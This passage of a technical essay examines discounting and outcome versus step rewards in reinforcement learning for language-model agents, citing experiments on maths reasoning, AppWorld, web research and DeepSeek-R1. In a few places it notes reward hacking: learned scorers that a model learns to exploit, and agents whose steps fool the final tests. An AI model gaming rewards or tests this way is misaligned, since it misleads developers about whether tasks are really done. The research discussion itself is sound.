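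Naik and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that it gives too much weight to the early part of the agent's life, since an agent in an endless task may never return to the states where it began. In the ticket example, if the first ticket is a billing question and γ is 0.9, procedure A scores higher on J, at 10.53 to B's 9.95. Procedure B earns more per step in the long run, so a designer who relies on J chooses the worse procedure because of the first ticket.

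This objective measures, up to a constant factor, the average reward the agent would earn if it were randomly sent back to the start. A proof in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) shows that if this happens with probability 1−γ at every step, the average reward is exactly (1−γ) times the discounted value from the start in the original task. With resets every 10 steps on average, procedure A would earn 1.05 per step and procedure B 0.99, because each reset brings another billing ticket.

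The discounted objective from a fixed start is well defined, and it is the right one for an agent that restarts at random. For an agent that never restarts, it measures performance on a different task. The objection doesn't apply to a repair agent, which begins each attempt with a new bug report and can use the undiscounted sum of rewards.

### Discounting as a computing aid

Someone who accepts all of this may still want γ below 1 in the algorithm. Average reward is harder to work with, partly because the Bellman equation no longer guarantees that errors shrink without discounting. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that proofs of convergence therefore need extra assumptions or give weaker guarantees. The algorithm also has to estimate r̄. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) shows that, with deep networks,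 one common method can degrade this estimate and destabilise learning. Even theorists who study average reward often work on a discounted problem with γ close to 1 and carry the result over to the average-reward problem, according to *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026).

The middle position is to leave the discount out of the goal but use it in the computation. A long sum of future rewards is a noisy measure of one action, because most of the later rewards depend on later choices and on chance. Discounting reduces this variance but introduces bias, a systematic difference between the algorithm's estimate and the undiscounted value.

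Nan Jiang and colleagues analysed a related trade-off in 2015, as *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports, for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. The agent plans with a smaller discount factor, γ, than the one in its goal. Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. The first comes from short-sightedness and falls as the planning γ rises. The second comes from errors in the model and grows with the number of policies that could be optimal under some possible model. At γ = 0 only immediate rewards matter, so if the agent knows the rewards, there is essentially one such policy. At a higher γ there are more, and some of them will look good only because the model is wrong.

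An intermediate γ gave the best results in their experiments, and the best γ rose as the agent had more data for its model. *POMRL* (2022) finds the same pattern. With unlimited data, the second part of the bound vanishes, so this reason for discounting no longer applies.

A test of *HaM-World* (2026), a learned model for controlling simulated machines, supports the same conclusion, although it varies the number of steps planned ahead rather than γ. The best number was between 6 and 14 on each of the four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's normal setting, because prediction errors accumulate along the plan.

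In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove that, for several methods of learning values, lowering γ is equivalent to leaving γ unchanged and adding a particular regularisation penalty, a term used in training so that a model fits less of the noise in its data. How much this helps depends strongly on the amount of data, how it is distributed and how quickly the environment mixes, meaning how soon its state stops depending on where it started. A γ that improved results on a small dataset may therefore be too low for a large one.

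The bias can also stop an agent from doing what a task requires. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that places extra value on information with one that plans only for reward. In two tasks that call for several observations before acting, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in one task and 22 in the other. The pattern was the same without discounting.

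### Temporal-difference learning and the roles of γ and λ

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the usual way to train a critic before a trajectory has ended. After each step, the algorithm compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next state:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α δ_t

The learning rate α controls the size of the correction, and δ_t is the TD error. If V is exact, the average TD error after an action equals that action's advantage. Without discounting, and under the policy that picks each repair route half the time, choosing route A moves the agent from a state worth 0.75 to one worth 0.70, so δ_t is −0.05.

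An algorithm can instead wait for the whole return and subtract V. That avoids relying on the critic's estimate for the next state, but it adds the randomness of everything that happens later. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, covers the range between these two methods with a second number, λ, from 0 to 1:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

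With λ = 0, Â_t is the first TD error. With λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, so Â_t is the discounted return minus V(s_t).

Suppose the agent takes route A and makes a bad edit on turn 12 that lowers its chance of success from 0.70 to 0.10, and the patch then fails on turn 20. With γ = 1, the TD errors are −0.05 on turn 1, −0.60 on turn 12 and −0.10 on turn 20. The estimated advantage of choosing route A is −0.05 if λ = 0, −0.43 if λ = 0.95 and −0.75 if λ = 1, because a higher λ attributes more of the damage from the bad edit to the first choice. Over many attempts, though, the later TD errors average to zero if the critic is exact, so all three settings give −0.05 on average and differ only in how noisy they are.

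With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, route A is worth 0.578 and route B 0.442, so even an exact critic gives route A an advantage of +0.068. Lowering either γ or λ reduces variance, but lowering γ also changes the quantity that the algorithm estimates, while lowering λ introduces bias only to the extent that the critic is wrong. A designer whose goal has no discount can therefore keep γ = 1 and reduce variance by lowering λ.

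Some evidence goes against that advice. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO to maximise undiscounted reward over at most 1,000 steps. They left out GAE so that its λ would not confuse the comparison, and tried five discount factors for the critic, from 0.95 to 1. The best discount factor was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually made performance worse.

Variance seems to be only part of the reason. When the researchers switched the critic to one-step TD targets, which are much less random, a γ below 1 still worked better. They then gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next, which should reduce noise further. With γ = 1, the extra samples significantly lowered performance in four of six tasks, which suggests that the critic predicted poorly for states it hadn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that values over a long horizon are harder for a network to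 represent. This finding is about learned critics, so it gives no direct reason to discount in a method such as GRPO, which doesn't use one.

### The mismatch in policy-gradient code

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises its value. For the discounted value J(π), that direction is

E[ Σ γ^(t−1) Q_γ(s_t, a_t) ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here ∇log π(a_t | s_t) is the change in the parameters that makes action a_t more likely. Q_γ discounts later rewards back to step t, and the outer factor γ^(t−1) discounts step t back to the start. Most code leaves out the outer factor. With γ = 0.99, that factor would give step 500 a weight of less than 0.7%, so the agent would learn very little from the later steps of a trajectory.

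Philip Thomas pointed out this mismatch in 2014. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) proved that the shortened update is not, in general, the gradient of some other objective either. In their example, the agent continues past step 1 with probability p₁ and then earns 1 with probability p₂, and each probability has its own parameter. The undiscounted value is p₁p₂ and the discounted value is γp₁p₂. The correct update for the discounted value is therefore the undiscounted update with both parameters' changes multiplied by γ. The shortened update multiplies only the first parameter's change by γ. If it were the gradient of some function, that function's two mixed second derivatives would be equal, but here one is γ times the other.

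In practice, an update that follows no objective may not lead to a good policy. Nota and Thomas construct a task in which it leads to the worst possible one. The agent has to use the same probabilities for actions a and b in every state. In the first state, a earns +1 and b earns −1. In the second, a earns −2 and b earns +2, but a then leads to a reward of +100 and b to −100. Always choosing a gives a total of 99, and always choosing b gives −99. With γ = 0, the common update considers only the immediate reward in each state but counts both states equally. The immediate gain from choosing b in the second state is twice as large as the gain from choosing a in the first, so the agent learns to choose b. Yet a has the higher undiscounted value and also the higher discounted value, which at γ = 0 counts only the first reward. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar failures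 are possible at γ = 0.99 in long tasks.

They also reviewed eight widely used algorithms, including PPO, and found that all eight omit the outer factor and that only one of the papers says so. In an October 2026 revision, they stress that their theorem is about the plain update, and that a complete algorithm may add components that change its behaviour.

These methods nevertheless work well in practice. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) offers an explanation by comparing the common update with the gradient of the undiscounted value. The two differ by a term for how the policy affects which states the agent visits, and the size of this term is at most proportional to 1−γ. The method has the usual guarantees for the undiscounted goal if the designer gradually lowers the learning rate towards 0 and raises γ fast enough that 1−γ shrinks at least in proportion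 to the learning rate.

*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the common update also reaches the best discounted value if the agent can set its behaviour separately in every state. This doesn't contradict the worst-policy example, because all states in that example share one parameter. Omitting the outer factor changes how much weight each state gets, and the weights matter only when the agent has to trade one state off against another. Naik and colleagues' argument also depends on such trade-offs. A neural network always shares parameters between states, so Wang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover it. In their tests with networks, the common update sometimes learned faster than the corrected one and sometimes slower, and the difference generally shrank as γ approached 1.

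Whether to restore the outer factor depends on why the designer uses γ. Zhang and colleagues built tasks in which the reward changes sign after a certain step, and the corrected update maximised discounted value better in those tasks. A designer who discounts because users may leave at any moment therefore has a reason to restore the factor. If γ is only a computing aid, Nota's result is a reason to leave the factor out and keep γ close to 1.

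## What discounting does to language-model agents

Researchers who train language models mostly use γ = 1, partly because of how they apply their algorithms. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language-model agents, explain that researchers usually apply GRPO to an agent by treating the whole attempt as one action with one reward, which leaves no later steps to discount. Their own algorithm gives each turn a separate return, and they set γ to 0.9 for games and question answering and to 1 for everything else.

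A γ below 1 gives the agent a reason to finish sooner. In experiments, agents have done this by cutting steps that contribute nothing, but also by cutting steps that hard tasks need.

### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues tested their prediction that a γ close enough to 1 shortens answers without lowering accuracy. They trained models on maths problems and multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens the model used for reasoning, excluding the final answer. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, fell by 0.5% to 1%. The models sometimes left out formatting tags that the automatic checker needs, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

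Some of their results were:

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | −22% |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | −37% |
| Phi-4, olympiad problems | 36.91% | 35.67% | −33% |

Ayoub and colleagues reported only settings that were at least as accurate in training as the undiscounted one, which partly explains the steady accuracy. The match carried over to the separate evaluation runs shown in the table. But a γ chosen without checking training accuracy might make the model less accurate. When they lowered γ further for a smaller model, its answers kept getting shorter and its accuracy could fall.

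The theory does not predict the ten-point gain on AMC 2023, a maths competition, because discounting is only supposed to choose between equally accurate policies. Where discounting shortened the answers, the researchers often sampled more of them so that both methods trained on a similar number of tokens. The extra samples may explain part of the gain.

### Agents that take turns

Discounting clearly reduced unnecessary guesses in a number-guessing game. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it "higher" or "lower" after each guess. An agent that halves the remaining range each time needs at most six guesses. Lower values of γ led to fewer turns, and the agent trained with γ = 0.9 learned to search by halving. In one game it guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, which left only 22. An agent trained with γ = 0.999 made ten guesses without finding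 the number and repeated one of them.

Liu and colleagues blame that failure on a lack of incentive to finish early. But an agent that runs out of guesses loses the final reward at any γ, so discounting probably also made the game easier to learn. Discounting is unusually safe in this game because the fastest strategy is also the most reliable.

Web research is a harder test, because an agent often can't tell in advance which searches will matter. In *IterResearch*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that keeps a running report of its findings instead of its full history. If the final answer was correct, turn t of a T-turn attempt earned γ^(T−t), with γ = 0.995. Compared with the standard version of their training algorithm, this reduced the average attempt from 19.13 turns to 18.04 (5.7%). Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose slightly, from 48.3% to 49.1%.

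Accuracy was lower with the discount on two of the six benchmarks, BrowseComp (37.3%, down from 38.3%) and its Chinese counterpart (45.2%, down from 45.6%). These differences are too small to rely on, though a discount would be expected to reduce accuracy on tasks like these, which require a lot of browsing. Before reinforcement learning, the agent took only 16.45 turns on average, so training made attempts longer both with and without the discount, and the discount only limited the increase.

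*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares four values of the discount factor γ for a model that solves maths problems by writing and running code. Average accuracy on two benchmarks was 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1, and the paper recommends 0.9.

However, the scores at γ = 1 (no discounting) are identical to those of a run that also lacked the method's partial reward for failed attempts whose code resembles that of successful ones. When neither run had this partial reward, discounting lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%. Attempts were limited to three turns, so the comparison has little bearing on long tasks.

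### Losses on longer tasks

On longer tasks, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, found that discounting did serious damage. They trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent carries out a user's requests over as many as 50 turns. Their method gives credit to turns that make progress, and they ran it three times with γ = 1 and three times with γ = 0.95 for each of three model sizes. They did the same with GiGPO, an earlier method that also scores individual steps. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, with the standard deviation across runs:

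| Parameters | ProCredit, γ = 1 | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 64.7 ± 5.1 | 64.5 ± 3.8 |
| 9 billion | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 69.8 ± 2.2 |
| 35 billion | 78.7 ± 0.9 | 65.1 ± 7.4 | 74.4 ± 5.2 | 57.0 ± 3.3 |

With γ = 0.95, attempts were 9% shorter than under GRPO for the smallest model and 20% shorter for the middle one. With γ = 1 they were about as long as under GRPO. Ma and colleagues also divided the tasks by difficulty, according to how often agents trained with GRPO solved them:

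| Parameters and difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

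Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removed steps that medium and hard tasks require and left success on easy tasks almost unchanged. Success did fall most on medium and hard tasks, but the middle model also lost 6.6 points on easy ones.

Part of the loss is expected, because discounting at γ = 0.95 rewards trading some successes for speed. Finishing n turns sooner offsets multiplying the chance of success by 0.95^n. On hard tasks, the smallest model saved 4.4 turns, which would offset losing 20% of its successes, and it lost 11%. The middle model saved 7.1 turns, which would offset losing about 30%, but it lost half. This calculation is rough because the average turn counts include failed attempts, but it suggests that the middle model did worse on hard tasks even by the discounted measure.

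Ma and colleagues also tested applying the discount only to tasks on which every sampled attempt had succeeded, which should be safer because the agent can already solve them. The smallest model's success rate hardly changed, but the middle model's fell from 78.2% to 73.6% and the largest model's from 78.7% to 74.3%. On hard tasks, the middle model took 28.1 turns instead of 31.2 and succeeded 15.4% of the time instead of 19.4%. It seems to have learned to finish early in general, even on tasks where it needed the extra turns.

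Shorter attempts may not explain all of the loss in performance. The results of the discounted runs varied much more for ProCredit, which suggests that the discount also made learning less stable. Ma and colleagues report lengths only for the two smaller models, so it's unclear whether the largest model lost its 13 points because it finished too early.

### How much weight each discount leaves

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from the strength of the discount. After 30 turns, γ = 0.95 leaves a reward with 0.21 of its weight, while γ = 0.995 leaves 0.86. The table shows how much weight the final reward has at the first turn of a typical attempt:

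| Experiment | γ per turn | Turns | Weight at the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 0.9 | 6 | 0.59 |
| Maths with code | 0.9 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Web research | 0.995 | 19 | 0.91 |
| AppWorld, hard tasks | 0.95 | 31 | 0.21 |

At γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 turns, shorter than the average undiscounted attempt at a medium or hard AppWorld task. At 0.995 it is 200 turns, about six times the 32-turn limit that Chen and colleagues used in training.

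When the discount applies to every token, γ = 0.9999 multiplies a final reward by 0.98 over the roughly 200 tokens of a GSM8K answer, but by only 0.37 over 10,000 tokens.

Whether a discount does harm depends on both the weight and what the extra steps achieve. In the guessing game they achieve nothing, so a weight of 0.59 was harmless. At γ = 0.95, ten extra turns are worth taking only if they raise the chance of success by two thirds, say from 45% to 75%. At γ = 0.995, a rise from 45% to 47.3% is enough. Many useful checks or searches would justify ten extra turns at γ = 0.995, but few would at γ = 0.95.

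The AppWorld result is therefore good evidence against γ = 0.95 on tasks of 20 to 30 turns, but not against every γ below 1, because Ma and colleagues tested no value between 0.95 and 1. Anyone trying discounting should choose γ to suit the longest important tasks and measure success on those tasks separately. Under the rule that Ayoub and colleagues used, matching average training accuracy, a gain on many easy tasks could mask a loss on a few hard ones.

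### Discounting and group comparison

Liu and colleagues call the incentive from γ < 1 incompatible with GRPO, which is true if the reward is the plain total for the attempt. Ayoub and colleagues avoided the problem by discounting each attempt's reward before GRPO compared it with the others. Combining discounting with GRPO this way works, but it changes how strong the discount is.

Suppose GRPO is applied to four successful attempts at a task, two taking 20 turns and two taking 60. At γ = 1, every advantage is 0. At any lower γ, the short attempts get +1 and the long ones −1. These values are the same at 0.95 and 0.9999 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the difference between the discounted rewards. If instead one 20-turn attempt and one 60-turn attempt succeed and the other two fail, then at γ = 0.999 the successes get +1.04 and +0.96 and the failures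 −1, so length has little effect on the advantages.

This weakens the theoretical case for a γ close to 1, which depends on the pressure to be brief becoming too small to outweigh any difference in success. Under GRPO's scaling, that pressure stays at full strength on tasks that the agent always solves. This would be harmless if the agent became briefer only on those tasks, but the AppWorld test suggests that it may become briefer on others too. Ma and colleagues don't divide their turn scores by the standard deviation, so the effect under GRPO could be larger or smaller. An engineer can avoid the problem by leaving out GRPO's division, or by dropping groups in which every attempt succeeds, as Golubev and colleagues do.

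Discounting turn by turn can also give the early turns of a successful attempt below-average scores, because Chen, Ding, Ma and their colleagues all compare a turn's return with an average over turns at different positions. If every attempt succeeds in 30 turns and γ is 0.95, the last turn gets 1, the first gets 0.23 and the average is 0.52, so the first turn scores about 0.3 below average. Over many attempts this does no systematic harm, because every possible first action gets the same reduction and the effects cancel. In a group of eight attempts they may not cancel, which could be one reason the discounted AppWorld runs varied so much.

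### Length penalties and turn limits

Yang and colleagues report that current methods for controlling length change the reward and keep γ at 1, and they leave open whether a discount would help. Liu and colleagues point out that some researchers who use GRPO adjust the maximum number of turns instead. None of the five experimental papers above compares a discount with a penalty or a limit that shortens attempts by the same amount, so the reasons for choosing one over another come mainly from how each one works.

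A flat penalty subtracts the same amount for every turn, whereas a discount removes a share of the reward the agent can still expect. On hard AppWorld tasks, the undiscounted middle model succeeds 19.4% of the time and takes 31.2 turns on average. A penalty of 0.01 per turn would subtract an average of 0.31, more than the model's expected reward of 0.19, so it would score higher by giving up at once. Discounting can't make giving up score higher when rewards are 0 or 1, because the return is never negative.

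A discount is therefore safer for tasks that the agent rarely solves but where a success is worth many turns. If turns are expensive and success is worth little, the agent should give up, and a penalty is the better choice. A penalty that starts after a set number of turns, like the one Golubev and colleagues use, doesn't penalize the turns that most tasks need. But a penalty doesn't solve the scaling problem in GRPO. If the four attempts in the example above all succeed, a flat penalty of any size also produces advantages of +1 and −1.

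A turn limit does not reduce the reward until the agent reaches it, and then the agent loses the whole reward. The limit gives the agent no reason to solve an easy task in 10 turns instead of 30, and it rules out any task that needs more turns.

An engineer can raise the limit after training, though. Chen and colleagues trained their research agent with at most 32 turns, then allowed it up to 2,048 on 200 BrowseComp questions, where it averaged 80. They report its accuracy as 42.5% in one place and 50.1% in another, compared with 15.2% under the 32-turn limit. Training with a short limit and a mild discount hadn't stopped the agent from working longer when a question needed it.

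## The case for judging only the final outcome

Setting γ to 1 removes the pressure to finish early, so a repair attempt is worth exactly as much as its result. The simplest way to judge and train the agent is then to run the tests at the end and ignore everything before that.

The test result is already an imperfect measure of what the maintainer wants, as METR's 24-point gap showed. A step score is at best a prediction of the test result, so it adds a second source of error. If the prediction is wrong, training favours steps that look promising over steps that work. A reward for the outcome avoids this second error because its average over enough attempts is, by definition, the policy's value.

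Outcome supervision also leaves the agent free to find its own method. Suppose an engineer writes a rubric that gives credit for editing the function where the error shows up. The rubric favours repair route A over the more reliable route B only because the engineer didn't think of route B. The final tests favour route B even if nobody knows it exists. (The same freedom extends to any sequence of steps that fools the tests.)

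Outcomes also take little work to judge where a checker exists. Judging a 60-turn attempt by its outcome takes one test run, whereas scoring its steps takes 60 judgments, each of which requires some idea of where the attempt is heading.

### DeepSeek-R1

Before 2025, most researchers assumed that a model would learn more from feedback on each step than from feedback on the final result. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) calls this the conventional wisdom and notes that it led to heavy investment in collecting step-by-step data.

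Opinion shifted in January 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described how the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a reasoning model on outcomes. DeepSeek gave the first version, R1-Zero, problems in maths, coding and logic, and used simple rules to check its final answers against known ones or its code against test cases. R1-Zero also earned an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Training used GRPO with 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per update, for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts.

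Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's responses grew longer, and it began checking its work and trying alternative approaches, although it received no reward specifically for doing either. The researchers had also skipped the usual first stage of imitating worked solutions, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The result showed that a model can learn to reason well without step scores, but it didn't show that step scores are unhelpful.

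Guo and colleagues tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing and complicates the process. They still found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and warned that their failure didn't prove the approach unworkable.

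The last of these reasons applies to any learned scorer. Guo and colleagues also avoided using learned models to score final outcomes on reasoning problems. The finished R1 model also had to handle general requests, where no rule can check the answer, so they used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in that stage, because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. R1 therefore supports judging only the final outcome when there is a reliable way to check it.

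Defining a step is less of a problem for agents, because each turn is a natural unit. It is still hard to judge whether a turn helped. For example, a command that finds nothing may have ruled out the most likely cause of a bug.

R1 was weak at software engineering, where slow tests had kept DeepSeek from applying reinforcement learning on a large scale. Golubev and colleagues later trained their repair agent on final test results, with only a length penalty added. But much of the research on long tasks has since moved back towards step-level feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long-running agents from 2024 to July 2026. It finds that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by constructing step-level signals for both training and evaluation.

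The survey is better evidence of what researchers work on than of which methods work, and one person classified the papers, largely by rule. It also contains a reason to keep measuring outcomes. Chen, Wang and Qu warn that the step signals used in training and in evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, an agent could score well on both without getting better at finishing tasks, and only a measure of the outcome would reveal it.

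### How many attempts a comparison takes

The main cost of relying on outcomes is that a whole trajectory yields a single pass or fail. To compare two agents with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent attempts each agent needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

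| True success rates | Attempts per agent |
|---|---|
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% and 71% | 32,600 |

The repair set-up mentioned earlier used an average of 131,000 tokens per attempt. At that rate, it takes about 330 million tokens to distinguish an agent that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 75% of the time. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and if each agent attempts each task once, the smallest difference one could detect with the same reliability is about 8 percentage points.

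Running both agents on the same tasks reduces the number of attempts needed, because some tasks are easy for both and others are hard for both. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the number falls from 1,250 to about 625. It still grows with the inverse square of the difference between the agents' success rates, so a developer who improves an agent one point at a time can't confirm each improvement from outcomes alone at a reasonable cost.

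### When every attempt fails

In training, the problem is worse for tasks the agent rarely solves. The agent learns nothing from a GRPO group in which all 16 attempts fail, just as it learns nothing when all 16 succeed. A failed attempt that was one edit away from success gets the same score as one that never opened the right file.

Suppose each turn goes right 95% of the time and a single mistake ruins the attempt:

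| Turns needed | Attempts that succeed | Groups of 16 with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.8% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 91% |

Real agents can often recover from a mistake, which makes these figures too pessimistic. But success can fall faster than multiplication predicts. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school maths problems together so that each answer fed into the next problem, and checked only the last answer. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.8% of three-problem chains, but it solved 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require extra skills that single problems don't teach, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

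The model scored 3.6% on five-problem chains, and training it only on these chains brought no improvement. Training on a random mixture of lengths, with the same amount of computing, didn't help either. A curriculum that began with single problems and added one problem to the chain at each stage raised accuracy on five-problem chains to 9.8%, with the reward still depending only on the final answer.

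Most of that gain came before the model had trained on any five-problem chains, since training on chains of up to four problems had already brought it to 9.2%. Each stage makes success at the next length more common, which gives the next stage more successful attempts to learn from. Motwani and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with chain length when training directly on the full length, but only polynomially with the curriculum. Training with step rewards needs a number comparable to the curriculum's.

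In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to agents, starting with short interactions and gradually allowing longer ones. Their agents matched or beat two 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, across 27 tasks.

A curriculum of this kind needs shorter versions of the task, which are easy to make for chained maths problems but not for a bug that takes 60 turns to trace. Without them, nearly all the data can be wasted. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports a setting in which only about 0.2% of trajectories were usable for training with outcome rewards alone, compared with about 95% under its own method.

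### How training degrades as tasks get longer

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so it is difficult to tell how much the length itself affects training. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* by building tasks that require the same decision rules and reasoning and differ only in how many actions a solution takes. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable. They attribute this to exploration, because a longer task gives the agent more chances to go wrong before it sees a success, and to credit assignment, because the reward gives less information about each action.

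Reducing the number of decisions was the remedy that worked. Kim and colleagues did this either by giving agents higher-level actions that each combine several steps, or by splitting the goal into subgoals. Both methods made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Higher-level actions are compatible with judging only the outcome, but subgoals are closer to step supervision if the agent earns a reward for reaching them.

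Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, give figures for the decline with a reward only at the end. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to solve Sudoku puzzles by filling in one cell per turn. The table shows the share of puzzles solved, by the number of empty cells:

| Training method | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0% |
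| GRPO, better of two settings | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| Evolution strategies | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

PPO did best on the shortest puzzles but collapsed on the longest. Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the critic, which never learned to predict a reward that arrived rarely and late. GRPO, which has no critic, raised success on the longest puzzles from 10.4% to 40.6%.

Evolution strategies, which Zheng and colleagues recommend, also uses only the final result. It adds random changes to all the model's parameters, runs each altered model on whole puzzles, and moves the parameters towards the changes that scored well. Its lead on the longest puzzles suggests that some of the trouble with outcome rewards comes from the training algorithm. However, each test set had only 32 puzzles, so a lead of 12.5 points amounts to four puzzles. Puzzles with more empty cells also have fewer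 clues, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length as well as Kim and colleagues' tasks do.

The theoretical explanation starts from the form of the policy-gradient update. With a baseline b, such as the group average, a trajectory of H actions contributes

(R − b) × Σ ∇log π(a_t | s_t)

Every action adds a term to the sum, and the same number, R − b, multiplies every term. If the terms are roughly uncorrelated and no single action has much influence on the result, the variance of the update grows in proportion to H. A 60-turn task would then need three times as many attempts per update as a 20-turn task to get the same noise. In evolution strategies, one random change to the parameters applies to the whole attempt, so there is no sum over actions. Zhang cautions that this ratio does not hold in every case, because the variance also depends on the baseline, the correlations between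 terms and the trajectories the policy produces.

Another way to avoid long training tasks is to train on short ones and hope the skill carries over. Kim and colleagues found that agents trained with a reduced horizon generalised better to longer versions of the task. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found much less transfer. A small model trained on four-step tasks completed all of them, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. Even when the researchers supplied all the correct earlier steps, it chose the right next action only 50.4% of the time in sixteen-step tasks. That model learned by imitating correct actions, not from rewards, so the two findings don't directly conflict, but success on short tasks doesn't guarantee success on long ones.

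### How much data outcomes require in theory

Jia and colleagues ask whether outcome data are less informative than step data regardless of the algorithm used. They consider offline learning, in which the learner receives a fixed set of n trajectories from an earlier policy, π_data, and has to estimate the value of a different policy, π. Process supervision records the true reward of every step, while outcome supervision records only each trajectory's total reward, R, which lies between 0 and 1.

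Their method estimates step rewards from observed totals. It uses least squares to choose, from a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards add up most closely to those totals. The fitted function, r̂, supplies the missing step rewards, which any algorithm designed for step rewards can then use.

The danger is that r̂ fits the totals only for trajectories like those in the data, while π may behave differently. How much this matters depends on coverage, for which there are two measures. Let d_π(τ) be the probability that π produces trajectory τ, and d_π(s, a) the probability that it reaches state s at a given step and takes action a there. Then

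C_traj = max over trajectories of d_π(τ) / d_data(τ)

C_sa = max over steps, states and actions of d_π(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

A low value means that whatever π does, the data contain it reasonably often. C_sa is never larger than C_traj and can be far smaller. Suppose a task has 60 steps, with one state and two possible actions at each. The data come from choosing actions at random, and π always chooses the first. At every step, half of the data contain π's action, so C_sa is 2. But the probability of choosing the first action at all 60 steps is 1 in 2⁶⁰, so C_traj is about 10¹⁸.

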